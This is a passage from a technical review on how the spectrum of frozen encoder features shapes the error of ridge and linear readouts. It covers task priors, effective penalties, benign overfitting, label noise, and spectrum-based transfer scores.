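Under an equal-weights prior, the true weight on every principal direction has the same expected square. Batra and colleagues assume this prior and justify it by the principle of maximum entropy, under which one chooses the least committal distribution consistent with what one knows. An equal-power prior instead gives every whitened direction the same expected target power.

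Take σ²/n = 1 again. If the expected squared weight is 1 in each direction, the best penalty is 1 for both encoders, so the errors match the earlier ridge example with λ = 1. The uneven encoder has lower prediction error (0.75 against 1.00) but higher weight error (1.25 against 1.00). If the expected target power is 1 in each direction instead, the uneven encoder has higher prediction error, as in the 50% row of the table above.

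Under the equal-weights prior, the errors contributed by a direction with eigenvalue μ simplify to

prediction error: μ/(μ + 1)

weight error: 1/(μ + 1)

The prediction error is a concave function of the eigenvalue μ, so it grows more slowly as μ rises. Moving variance from ear shape to body size therefore lowers the prediction error for ear shape more than it raises the error for body size. By Jensen's inequality, equal eigenvalues give the largest total prediction error for a fixed total variance. The weight error is convex in μ, so by the same inequality equal eigenvalues give the smallest total weight error.

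Under the prior that Batra and colleagues use, and with a tuned penalty, isotropic features are the worst choice for predictions. They recommend these features, but their theorem concerns weights rather than predictions.

Under the equal-power prior, the matching rule gives a best shrinkage factor of 0.5 in both directions, and the even encoder applies it with λ = 1. The uneven encoder has two different eigenvalues, which get the same factor only when λ is zero, meaning no shrinkage. Its two best penalties, about 0.18 and 1.06, give the same error. The smaller one keeps most of the noise in body size, and the larger one discards most of the signal in ear shape.

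Neither prior is neutral, and the principle of maximum entropy doesn't settle which to use, because its result depends on whether one applies it to the weights on the raw features or on the whitened ones. The equal-weights prior favours uneven spectra, and in the extreme case it favours an encoder with eigenvalues (2, 0), whose prediction error is only 0.67. That encoder has discarded ear shape completely, but its error is low because the prior gives tasks about ear shape no variance once the feature is gone. To compare encoders on the same tasks, one should fix the target power first and then vary the spectrum.

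Classification offers a third version of "no preferred direction". *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) studies two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, where the difference between the class means is equally likely to point in any direction. Low-variance directions are now the most useful, because a difference of a given size is easier to detect where each class varies little. Suppose the class means differ by 1.41 in both body size and ear shape. The best linear classifier misclassifies 16% of examples if the encoder's within-class variances are (1, 1), but only 1.1% if they are an uneven (1.9, 0.1). Adding a ridge penalty of 1 to each variance when fitting the classifier removes part of this benefit, raising the uneven encoder's error rate to 5.5%.

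Dobriban and Wager also compare two covariance structures with similar condition numbers. A regularised classifier did far worse on one of them, although they had set the best achievable error at 1% for both. Ridge regression had almost the same error on the two, so a ranking of spectra for one kind of task doesn't necessarily hold for another.

### The inaccuracy principle

The two errors under the equal-weights prior are tied together. Adding λ times the weight error to the prediction error, with the tuned λ, gives

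prediction error + λ × weight error = dσ²/n

for any spectrum. In the example both encoders have a total of 2, as 1.00 + 1.00 or as 0.75 + 1.25. An encoder that makes prediction easier must make the weights harder to recover.

Dobriban and Wager call this the inaccuracy principle and prove an exact form of it for training sets of any size relative to d, as both grow large. They set the noise variance to 1. Let R_P be the prediction error including that noise, R_E the weight error, α² the expected squared length of the weight vector, and γ = d/n. For tuned ridge,

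1 − 1/R_P = γ(1 − R_E/α²)

When n is much larger than d, the left side is close to the added prediction error, and the equation reduces to the sum above. When n = d, it becomes R_E × R_P = α². With α² = 2, for example, an isotropic encoder has R_P = 2 and R_E = 1, so a correlated encoder that lowered R_P to 1.6 would have to raise R_E to 1.25. If the penalty isn't tuned, the product can only be larger.

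They explain this geometrically. If the features are highly correlated, the answers lie close to a low-dimensional subspace and are easy to predict, but many different weight vectors make nearly the same predictions, so the data aren't enough to identify the true one.

The principle also implies that, under this prior, the shape of the spectrum matters at intermediate signal strengths, where the best penalty λ falls within the range of the eigenvalues. With a very weak signal, the best penalty is much larger than every eigenvalue, and the error depends only on the average eigenvalue. With a very strong signal and more examples than features, the best penalty is close to zero, and the error equals that of least squares, whatever the spectrum.

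Like the sum, the principle depends on the equal-weights prior. Under the equal-power prior, the uneven encoder has a higher prediction error than the even encoder (1.38 against 1.00) and a higher weight error (5.8 or 8.7, depending on which of its two best penalties one uses, against 1.00).

### Strong features, weak features and a penalty of zero

Real targets needn't satisfy either prior. Richards and colleagues generalise both with a function Φ, which gives the expected squared weight at each eigenvalue. A constant Φ is the equal-weights prior, and Φ(μ) = 1/μ is the equal-power prior. They call a problem "easy" if Φ increases, meaning the target relies on high-variance directions even more than ridge assumes, and "hard" if Φ decreases. The equal-power prior is the hardest case they consider natural, because beyond it the low-variance directions would carry more signal than the high-variance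 ones. The framework also covers any fixed target, because the expected error on that target equals the average error under some prior of this form.

Their main example has two kinds of feature: strong features, which share a large eigenvalue ρ₁, and weak features, which share a small one ρ₂. Let half the features be of each kind, with twice as many features as examples, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the relative squared weights on the two kinds, which average 1. Richards and colleagues show that adding a little penalty to a readout with none makes it worse when

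(r²/σ²) · ρ₁ρ₂/(√ρ₁ + √ρ₂)² · [(φ₁√ρ₁ + φ₂√ρ₂)/(√ρ₁ + √ρ₂) − 1] > 1

where r² is the expected squared length of the weight vector. The bracket measures alignment. It is zero when φ₁ = φ₂, so under the equal-weights prior some penalty always helps as long as there is noise. With ρ₁ = 1.9 and ρ₂ = 0.1 and all the weight on strong features, the condition holds once r² exceeds about 24 times the noise variance.

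A ridge readout with no penalty can be the best one because the weak features act as a penalty. This can happen even when there are more features than examples, so that the readout fits its training answers exactly, noise included. Suppose there are 100 examples and 10,000 weak features, each with variance 0.001. Two different inputs have almost unrelated weak features, so these features affect the fit much as adding 10,000 × 0.001 / 100 = 0.1 to the ridge penalty λ would. Richards and colleagues tested this by adding pure noise features to a set of strong ones. As they added more noise features and tuned their variance, the error of the unpenalised readout approached that of tuned ridge on the strong features alone.

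If the weak features supply more shrinkage than the strong ones need, the best explicit penalty is negative. Wu and Xu give conditions for this. With fewer features than examples, the best penalty is never negative. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) relaxes their requirement that the weights and the eigenvalues line up perfectly, and finds negative penalties under a more general alignment condition when the signal is strong.

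Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, corrects the excess shrinkage differently, by multiplying the whole weight vector by a constant greater than 1. The setting is one with far more features than examples, and Freeman scales the target to have variance 1. Inflation helps when

Σ μ_i a_i² > (1 + σ²) Σ μ_i² / d

where the eigenvalues average 1. The left side is the average eigenvalue weighted by target power, and the sum on the right is the average eigenvalue weighted by the eigenvalues themselves. If target power is proportional to the spectrum, the two averages are equal and any noise breaks the condition. The target must therefore be *more* concentrated than the spectrum. An encoder can be strongly anisotropic and still, for such a target, not anisotropic enough.

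### When is ridge the best way to shrink?

Ridge is one of many shrinkage rules called spectral filters, which multiply the component along each principal direction of the sample by some function f of that direction's eigenvalue. Ridge uses f(s) = 1/(s + λ), and gradient descent stopped after a fixed number of steps uses a different f. Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026), in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*, work out when ridge has the lowest prediction error of all continuous filters, as n and d grow in proportion.

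Their condition compares two distributions over the eigenvalues of Σ. H counts every eigenvalue once, while G weights each eigenvalue by the squared true weight along its direction. If there is noise, ridge is the best filter exactly when λ has one particular value and G and H, each rescaled to sum to 1 over the positive eigenvalues, are equal. If they differ, no ridge penalty reaches the optimum.

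G and H agree when the average squared weight is the same in every band of eigenvalues, so the condition is the matching rule applied to bands instead of single directions. When no eigenvalue is zero, the best penalty is again σ²/n divided by the average squared weight. The theorem needs some regularity conditions, such as positive eigenvalues bounded away from zero, but it needs no task prior because it applies to a single fixed target. It also allows anisotropic features. In one of the paper's constructions, half the directions have variance 1 and the other half slightly more, and the condition holds because each half has half of the squared weight.

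An isotropic encoder always satisfies the condition, since all its eigenvalues fall in one band. Ridge is the best filter there because a filter can distinguish directions only by their eigenvalues, which are all equal. An isotropic encoder can still have a higher error than an anisotropic one. On the target with 95% of its power in body size, the best filter on the even encoder has an error of 1.00, while ridge on the uneven encoder has 0.75.

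Stark and colleagues also show that, with more features than examples, the best filter fits the training data exactly only if there is no noise and G equals H. This is compatible with Richards and colleagues' finding that zero penalty can be best despite noise, because they compare ridge penalties only with one another. Where they find zero to be the best penalty, G and H differ, and some filter outside the ridge family does better.

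### Worst-case, average and natural tasks

The disagreement about isotropy is largely a disagreement about tasks, and to a lesser extent about which error to measure.

| Work | Tasks | Error | Spectrum it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balestriero and LeCun (bias lemma) | The worst single task | Weights | Equal |
| Batra and colleagues | Average, equal-weights prior | Weights, bias only | Equal |
| Santoso and colleagues | The worst target of a given variance | Predictions | Equal |
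| Dobriban and Wager | Average, equal-weights prior | Both | Uneven for predictions, equal for weights |
| Das and Chaudhari | Natural tasks | Accuracy | Uneven |

In the first table, an adversary who puts all the target power in ear shape raises the uneven encoder's error to 1.61 but can't change the even encoder's error of 1.00. Balestriero and LeCun make a stronger claim, that their isotropic target minimises the *expected* risk over downstream tasks. For linear readouts, however, their bias lemma shows only that a bad task exists. Expected risk depends on a prior over tasks, and under the equal-weights prior with a tuned penalty, the uneven encoder has the lower expected prediction error.

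Even a worst-case argument can favour anisotropy if it restricts which tasks the adversary can choose. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026), a study of encoders that learn by predicting one view of an input from another, describes task structure with a matrix H (not the distribution above). If H is known, the covariance that does best in the worst case is proportional to H⁻¹, which is isotropic only when H is a multiple of the identity. If H is unknown, the paper concludes that no fixed covariance shape, isotropic or not, is the canonical choice.

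Anisotropy helps when tasks share favoured directions and the encoder gives those directions the most variance. Das and Chaudhari's objection that natural tasks have structure is plausible, but structure within each task isn't enough. Suppose half the tasks put 95% of their target power in body size and the other half put 95% in ear shape. Averaged across tasks, the two features have equal target power, and the uneven encoder's average error is 1.17, against 1.00 for the isotropic one, even with λ tuned for each task. The uneven encoder has the lower average error only if more than about 70% of the tasks are of the body-size kind.

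An average also hides how much the error varies between tasks. *Task Priors* (2025) treats a task as a graph over the inputs, puts a probability distribution over these graphs, and derives formulas for the mean and variance of performance over all tasks. These statistics agreed with the performance of linear readouts on data derived from ImageNet. The paper suggests training encoders for both a high mean and a low variance. In the two-feature example, the even encoder's error is the same for all targets of equal strength, while the uneven encoder's error ranges from 0.68 to 1.61. Someone who must guarantee a minimum standard on every task could reasonably accept a worse average to avoid the upper end of that range.

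To test whether a real encoder's spectrum suits a task, one can whiten the features, fit least squares, square each coefficient, and subtract σ²/n, the average amount that noise adds to the square. This estimates the target power a_i², and dividing by μ_i gives an estimate of the squared true weight. Under the matching rule, the squared weight should show no trend as μ_i rises. If it grows with μ_i, a steeper spectrum would serve the task better, and if it falls, a flatter one would. Estimates for single directions are noisy, so they are better averaged over bands of neighbouring directions and over as many tasks as possible.

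## How does the spectrum affect a readout trained on few samples?

The results so far assume a training set large enough for its covariance to resemble the true one, but engineers often have far less data. With 64 labelled sentences and an encoder of 768 features, a readout has twelve weights for every example, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. As the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, the readout approaches the shortest of these vectors. Which one is shortest depends on how large the features are in each direction, so the predictions depend on the spectrum, unlike those of least squares with enough data.

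### Why the sample covariance is wrong

A small sample makes a representation look more anisotropic than it is, which biases isotropy scores and distorts the readout. Suppose an encoder has 200 uncorrelated Gaussian features, each with variance 1, and we draw 100 examples. The true covariance eigenvalues all equal 1, but at least 100 of the sample eigenvalues are zero, and random matrix theory predicts that nearly all the others lie between 0.17 and 5.8.

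Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, describe the sample covariance as the true covariance multiplied by noise:

S = Σ^½ W Σ^½

Here W is the covariance of n points drawn from an isotropic Gaussian. W is close to the identity when n is much larger than d, but its eigenvalues spread widely when n and d are similar.

The 100 examples also span only 100 dimensions, half of the feature space, and the shortest weight vector that fits them lies in that subspace. Averaged over training sets, the readout recovers exactly half of each true weight. Having too few examples therefore shrinks the weights, on average, by as much as ridge with λ = 1 would with unlimited data.

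### The effective penalty

The size of this hidden penalty follows from one equation. The effective penalty κ is the solution of

κ = λ + (κ/n) Σ μ_i/(μ_i + κ)

where λ is the penalty the engineer chose and the μ_i are the true eigenvalues. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 for directions with eigenvalues far above κ, and near 0 for those far below. The sum is therefore a soft count of the directions that the readout fits. Calling it D, we can rewrite the equation as κ = λ/(1 − D/n), so κ grows as the fitted directions use up the examples.

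For example, with 200 features of variance 1 and λ = 0.1, κ is 0.11 for 2,000 examples and 1.18 for 100. When λ is zero, κ is zero if there are more examples than features, and if there are fewer, κ is the value that makes D equal to n.

Atanasov and colleagues also interpret κ as a threshold. The readout learns directions whose eigenvalues are well above κ and misses those well below it. When the k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−α), with α above 1, κ falls as n^(−α), so the readout learns new directions faster with extra examples if the spectrum is steep.

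At the other extreme, when every eigenvalue is far below κ, the equation gives κ ≈ (total variance)/n, and the readout keeps only a fraction of each weight, about nμ_i divided by the total variance. Freeman proves that this scaling holds as d/n grows without limit, which is why multiplying all the weights by a constant can help in this regime.

### The error formula

The expected squared error on a new example, including the noise in its answer, is approximately

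error = [ Σ (κ/(μ_i + κ))² a_i² + σ² ] / [ 1 − (1/n) Σ (μ_i/(μ_i + κ))² ]

The sum in the numerator is the shrinkage bias. It adds up each direction's target power a_i², multiplied by the square of the fraction the readout fails to learn.

The noise variance σ² appears alongside the bias because, as *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) shows, noise can be treated as one more feature with almost no variance and a very large true weight. The unlearned fraction for such a feature is 1, so all of its power contributes to the error.

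The denominator measures overfitting. It is near 1 when the readout fits few directions relative to n, and it approaches 0 as the number of fully fitted directions approaches n. Dividing by it inflates the bias as well as the noise, because signal in directions the readout misses acts like noise during training. The readout wrongly fits that signal using other directions, and the resulting errors differ from one training set to the next.

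When n is large, κ is close to λ, and the formula reduces to the last section's sum of lost signal and admitted noise, plus σ² for the noise in the new answer.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) write in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* that statisticians and physicists have derived this result many times by different routes. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses it. Karkada and colleagues warn that the formula is exact only in a limit where n and the number of directions in each band of eigenvalues grow together, and that no realistic problem meets the conditions, but they say experiments find its errors to be small even at modest n. For the isotropic encoder above and a target with signal variance 1, the formula gives an error of 0.50 + 2.00σ², and an exact calculation gives 0.50 + 2.01σ².

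### An example with 200 features

The table compares this isotropic encoder with two anisotropic ones. All three encoders have a total variance of 200. Each readout is trained on 100 examples without a penalty, and its target has a signal variance of 1. The signal lies either in the first 20 directions or in the rest.

| Spectrum | κ | Error, signal in the first 20 directions | Error, signal in the rest |
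|---|---|---|---|
| 200 eigenvalues of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 + 2.0σ² | 0.50 + 2.0σ² |
| 20 of 9.1 and 180 of 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 + 2.2σ² | 0.69 + 2.2σ² |
| 20 of 9.1 and 18,000 of 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.00 + 1.2σ² | 1.23 + 1.2σ² |

In the second row, the readout from the anisotropic encoder keeps 99% of a weight on a strong direction and 45% of a weight on a weak one. With 100 examples, it learns the target almost perfectly if the signal lies in the strong directions, but has an error of 0.69 if the signal lies in the weak ones. The readout from the isotropic encoder has an error of 0.50 wherever the signal lies.

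Without noise, the second encoder beats the isotropic one whenever its 20 strong directions carry more than about 27% of the target power. Those directions are a tenth of the total, so moderate alignment with the target is enough.

A penalty widens the gap between the two encoders when the target is well aligned. With σ² = 0.25, the best penalty cuts the second encoder's error from 0.56 to 0.32, because it can suppress the 180 weak directions while barely shrinking the strong ones. It cuts the isotropic encoder's error only from 1.00 to 0.89, because with equal eigenvalues any penalty shrinks signal and noise alike. If the signal lies in the weak directions, the best penalty reduces the second encoder's error only from 1.24 to 1.14. For comparison, always predicting the average answer gives an error of 1.25.

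Without a penalty, adding examples can make predictions worse. For the isotropic encoder, the noise term is 2σ² with 100 examples, 20σ² with 190, and infinite with 200, where the readout has just enough weights to fit every answer. It falls back to 2σ² with 400. The second encoder's noise term is also about 20σ² with 190 examples. A well-chosen penalty λ removes this peak.

The pattern is similar at realistic sizes. Consider a readout trained on 64 examples from an anisotropic encoder with 768 features, whose eigenvalues fall as 1/k, roughly the decay that Ghosh and colleagues found in the deepest layers of vision encoders. If target power is proportional to the eigenvalues, the unpenalised error is about 0.53 + 1.3σ². With an isotropic encoder it is 0.92 + 1.1σ², so the readout has learned very little. If target power is instead spread equally over the 768 directions, the anisotropic encoder's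 error rises to 1.14 + 1.3σ², worse than the isotropic encoder's.

### When is it harmless to fit the noise?

All the readouts in the table fit their training answers exactly, noise included. The noise nevertheless costs much less in the third row than in the second. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when this happens. They study the shortest weight vector that fits the data and define two quantities for the eigenvalues that remain after removing the largest k:

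r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)/μ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} μ_i²

The second is the participation ratio of the tail. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. As long as k* is small compared with n, the added error from noise is, up to constant factors,

σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* strong directions. The second is the error from noise that the readout fits using the tail directions, and it is small only if the tail has many more than n directions of similar size. Each weak direction then absorbs a little of the noise, and little of it affects predictions on new inputs because different inputs have almost unrelated weak features.

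The theorem gives only rough magnitudes because its constants are unspecified. With k = 20, the bracketed sum is 0.2 + 0.56 for the encoder with 180 weak directions and 0.2 + 0.006 for the one with 18,000. The error formula gives added errors of 1.24σ² and 0.24σ². The smaller figure is the added error of least squares on the 20 strong directions alone. The participation ratio of the whole spectrum is 24 for both encoders, so it cannot distinguish them.

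Bartlett and colleagues also require the total variance, measured in units of the largest eigenvalue, to be small compared with n. Otherwise the readout may fail to find the signal. A spectrum that meets all the conditions has a few strong directions and a long, nearly flat tail. With infinitely many features and a fixed covariance, eigenvalues of the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1) meet them only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. The conditions are easier to meet with finitely many features, where adding a little isotropic variation to a rapidly decaying spectrum is enough if d is much larger than n.

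Frozen encoders with a few thousand features can meet this condition only when the training set is very small. An encoder with 768 features has too few dimensions to absorb the noise in 1,000 labels without hurting predictions, so the readout needs a regularisation penalty or many more examples.

### Does the formula work for real networks?

Neural features are not Gaussian, so the formula needs testing, which Wei and colleagues did with ResNets. For each image, they used the gradient of the network's output with respect to every parameter as the features. Ridge regression on these "tangent" features approximates fine-tuning the whole network. There are millions of features and at most tens of thousands of images, so d is far larger than n. They compared networks with random parameters to networks pretrained on ImageNet, across five image datasets and a wide range of sample sizes and ridge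 penalties.

Nobody knows the true eigenvalues or target powers of such features, and Wei and colleagues show that the sample eigenvalues approach the true ones very slowly. They therefore tested an equivalent that requires only training data, a 1970s method called generalised cross-validation. One first estimates κ from

1/κ ≈ (1/n) Σ 1/(μ̂_j + λ)

where the μ̂_j are the n eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between training examples, divided by n. One then multiplies the training error by (κ/λ)². Wei and colleagues prove that the result approaches the error formula, and the true error, when the features satisfy a standard law of random matrix theory.

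Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between predicted and measured error was between 0.979 and 0.999 in the five tabulated settings. An alternative that uses the eigenvalues and the equal-weights prior did worse, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.98, even though its signal and noise levels were fitted to the measured errors. A measure based on the length of the fitted weight vector had correlations from −0.48 to −0.79, so it tended to predict higher error where the measured error was lower. This is further evidence that large weights need not mean bad predictions.

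They then asked why trained networks generalise better than random ones. They modelled the i-th eigenvalue as i^(−1−γ) and the squared true weight on that direction as i^(−δ). When labels have little noise and the penalty is well chosen, the error should fall as n^(−(γ+δ)).

| Images and network | Parameters | Eigenvalue exponent, 1 + γ | Squared-weight exponent, δ | Predicted rate, γ + δ | Measured rate |
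|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | random | 1.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| | pretrained | 1.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | random | 1.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| | pretrained | 1.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | random | 1.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| | pretrained | 1.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

On CIFAR-100, doubling the training set cuts the error by about 8% for the pretrained network and 1% for the random one. Pretraining flattened the spectrum in every case, which would slow learning if the true weights stayed the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps by improving alignment, despite the slower eigenvalue decay.

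This conclusion partly reflects how they measure alignment. Target power is the eigenvalue times the squared weight, so it falls as i^(−(1+γ+δ)), and the predicted error is roughly the target power beyond the first n directions. The rate therefore depends on how fast target power falls, and not separately on the spectrum's exponent. In these terms, pretraining helps because it moves target power towards the leading directions, and the flatter spectrum does not worsen the rate.

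All six values of δ in the table are negative, so the true weights get larger as the eigenvalues get smaller. By the matching rule, a flatter spectrum would suit these tasks better. The mismatch is smaller for the pretrained networks, but still present.

Karkada and colleagues tested parts of the theory on different data, using images from three collections. They predicted the error of kernel regression, which is ridge regression on nonlinear functions of the input, from the covariance of the images and an estimate of the target power. Their predictions became much worse when they treated the images as isotropic.

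They also found target power hard to estimate. With 80,000 images and 30,000 polynomial features, plain least squares gave poor estimates, partly because it fitted weak features as readily as strong ones. Removing the overlaps between features one at a time, starting with the strongest, worked better. Anyone who checks the matching rule on a real encoder with few examples per feature could have the same problem.

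*RAPTOR* (2026), a study of penalised logistic readouts on language-model embeddings, finds that classification accuracy mainly follows the ratio n/d, as high-dimensional theory predicts. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) extends the ridge theory to arbitrary fixed representations, including those of pretrained models.

### Predicting brain responses

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, applied the same formula to recorded brain activity. Neuroscientists often judge how brain-like an image network is by fitting a linear readout from its features to such recordings. Canatar and colleagues fitted readouts from 516 layers of 32 vision networks to recordings from four visual areas of the brain. The recordings from V1 and V2 used 135 texture images, and those from V4 and IT used 3,200 images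 of objects. They trained on 60% of the images with a penalty of 10⁻¹⁴, so κ came almost entirely from the shortage of examples.

The formula explained 97% of the variation in measured error across layers for V4 and IT, and 90% for V1 and V2. The theory treats brain responses as noise-free, although they are noisy, and 81 training images is few for a result that is exact only in a large limit.

They used the formula to separate the effect of the spectrum from that of alignment. They combined the eigenvalues of one network with the target powers of another and computed the error that this hybrid would have. For area IT, they did this with a trained ResNet-50 and a random one. The trained network's target powers gave a low error with either set of eigenvalues. Swapping the eigenvalues made little difference, although the random network's eigenvalues fell much faster. This agrees with the interpretation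 of Wei and colleagues' table in terms of target power.

Canatar and colleagues took the first and last layers of each network and paired the eigenvalues of one with the target powers of the other. For area V1, the first layer's eigenvalues gave a lower error than the last layer's with either set of target powers. For IT, the last layer's target powers gave the lower error. The participation ratio of the features did not correlate well with the error, as expected, since it ignores the target.

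### Noisy labels and discarded directions

Deleting low-variance directions before fitting might help if they carry little signal. Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, using three image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They drew 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels with a wrong class chosen at random. They then kept only the top principal directions of the frozen features, fitted a logistic readout, and measured accuracy on 10,000 correctly labelled test images. The accuracies below are averages over three runs for each number of directions kept.

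| Network (features) | Wrong labels | All directions | Best cut | Directions kept at best cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (512) | 0% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 512 |
| | 20% | 73.6% | 79.0% | about 60 |
| | 40% | 64.0% | 76.7% | about 40 |
| VGG-16 (512) | 0% | 80.7% | 80.7% | about 400 |
| | 20% | 70.6% | 76.6% | about 100 |
| | 40% | 60.4% | 73.2% | about 60 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (1,280) | 0% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 1,280 |
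| | 20% | 68.3% | 86.1% | about 60 |
| | 40% | 49.0% | 85.0% | about 60 |

Discarding directions did not improve accuracy when the labels were correct, but it raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by 36 percentage points when 40% of the labels were wrong. In all three networks, the first 40 directions held at least 98.5% of the variation between class averages, so discarding the rest removed little of the signal.

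As a control, Wang and Zhang also projected the features onto the same number of randomly chosen directions, which mix strong and weak ones, and obtained roughly 40 to 75% of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from having fewer weights to fit, which argues against concluding that low-variance directions are especially prone to memorising noise.

Noise adds an expected error of σ²d/(n − d − 1) to a least-squares readout fitted on d directions from n examples, where σ² is the noise variance. This formula is only a guide to logistic readouts, but it shows why using fewer directions can help when samples are few. With 5,000 examples, the added error is about 34% of the noise variance for 1,280 directions and 1.2% for any 60. The top principal directions do better than random ones because they keep more of the signal.

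The large gains also depend on the software's weak default penalty, which is only 0.0001 on the per-sample scale. In a second experiment, Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images for choosing settings and fitted the readouts on the other 4,000. For EfficientNet-B0 with 40% wrong labels, accuracy was 50.2% for the default readout on all directions, 84.1% for the best cut, and 85.9% for a readout on all directions with a tuned penalty. The tuned readout on all directions was the most accurate in all six noisy settings, 0.6 to 2.7 points above a readout with both the cut and the penalty tuned.

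A cut keeps some directions whole and deletes the others, while a penalty shrinks weak directions gradually and can preserve the little signal they contain. The penalty can treat weak directions this way only because their variances are small. On whitened features, it would shrink every direction equally and lose this advantage, but Wang and Zhang did not test that case.

Cutting directions helps less when there are many classes, because the signal needs more directions. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and about 50 training images for each, keeping all the directions was still best when 20% of the labels were wrong. The best cut raised accuracy by 1.7 points with 40% wrong labels, and by 4.3 points with 60%, from 28.7% to 33.0%.

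## Can the spectrum alone predict how well an encoder transfers?

Researchers usually measure how well an encoder transfers by fitting and testing a readout on every labelled dataset of interest. A score computed from the eigenvalues would take much less work because it needs only unlabelled inputs. Several groups have proposed such scores and reported that they correlate with accuracy. The correlations are strongest among encoders that differ only in a few training settings, and they weaken or change sign in mixed collections of encoders.

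### Decay, rank and LiDAR

In 2022 Ghosh and colleagues proposed α-ReQ, which scores an encoder by the decay exponent α of its spectrum. Among the networks they measured, those with α closer to 1 tended to recognise objects and scenes more accurately.

Ghosh and colleagues based their argument on theory about infinitely many features. In that theory, α below 1 would make the total variance infinite, and the conditions for harmless overfitting hold only at α = 1. They acknowledge that a real encoder has finitely many features and that its total variance is finite whatever α is, so they added a simulation. It was a linear regression with more features than examples, fitted by gradient descent from zero. Training and test error were both low near α = 1 and high above it. A model with more features than examples can fit its training data exactly, so the high training error means that gradient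 descent had not finished. The simulation may therefore show slow fitting along low-variance directions and be weak evidence about generalisation.

Garrido and colleagues based RankMe on the fact that if an encoder's features span only R directions, a linear readout's predictions have rank at most R + 1, so the readout cannot fully fit a label matrix of higher rank. Increasing the feature rank raises this limit until the rank exceeds the number of classes. They trained 110 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods, for each method varying the learning rate, the weight decay and the settings that most directly affect rank, then fitted readouts on 11 datasets. Within a method, accuracy generally rose with RankMe, but on a dataset of car models, the VICReg encoder with the highest rank was not the best. They call high rank necessary but not sufficient.

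They also used RankMe to choose training settings. Across nine sweeps, each varying one setting, the models chosen with RankMe averaged 0.3 points lower ImageNet accuracy than models chosen using labels, when the readout used the projector's output. Models chosen with α-ReQ averaged 5.7 points lower, and in one sweep selection with α-ReQ gave a model with 36.2% accuracy when one with 59.7% was available.

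RankMe values measured on ImageNet and on the other datasets had a correlation above 0.99, so measuring RankMe on one dataset is enough. But this also means RankMe ranks the encoders in nearly the same order for satellite photographs as for plants and animals. If different encoders are best for the two tasks, its ranking must be wrong for at least one of them.

In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) objected that a linear map can change the spectrum arbitrarily, and that even a random map can have a high effective rank without being useful. The two-feature encoders with eigenvalues (1, 1) and (1.9, 0.1) illustrate the first point. Their RankMe values are 2 and 1.62, but least squares makes identical predictions from both.

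LiDAR treats each training image as a class of its own, whose members are altered copies of that image. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the class means, and Σ_w the average covariance within classes plus a small multiple of the identity. LiDAR is the entropy-based effective rank of

Σ_w^(−½) Σ_b Σ_w^(−½)

LiDAR gives little weight to directions along which altered copies of one image differ as much as different images do. If the small multiple of the identity is negligible, an invertible linear map of the features leaves the eigenvalues of LiDAR's matrix unchanged, so the objection about linear maps does not apply. However, it uses more than the feature spectrum, because computing it requires knowing which alterations the encoder was trained with.

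Thilak and colleagues compared how well RankMe and LiDAR rank encoders trained with I-JEPA, which learns to predict the representation of hidden parts of an image. They used Kendall's τ, the share of encoder pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Over a grid of settings, τ was 0.58 for RankMe and 0.82 for LiDAR, which means they ranked 79% and 91% of pairs correctly. When only the size of the hidden region varied, RankMe's τ fell to 0.29. But when they drew all the settings at random, the two scores did about equally well (0.83 and 0.84), and RankMe computed on altered images did better than either (0.90). Every comparison was between models of the same class.

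### Fifty-two image classifiers

Yadav studied 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 model families, with between 1.2 and 306 million parameters, and computed the participation ratio of each classifier's last-layer features from 2,000 images. The correlation between participation ratio and accuracy was 0.64 using CIFAR-10 images and 0.50 using ImageNet images. Controlling for the logarithm of the number of parameters raised these correlations to 0.75 and 0.67.

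The figure of 0.75 seems to relate the models' ImageNet accuracy to the shape of their features on CIFAR-10 images, although Yadav calls the result a transfer test. The methods section describes computing features of CIFAR-10 images but does not mention fitting a readout to CIFAR-10 labels. The accuracies given for the 52 models, from 58.1% to 85.8%, are for ImageNet.

The correlation is also less certain than it looks, because models in one family share a design and often a training recipe. A partial correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.85 if all 52 models were independent, but about 0.31 to 0.93 if there were 13 independent observations, one per family. Yadav controlled for parameter count but not for the number of features, the training recipe or the family.

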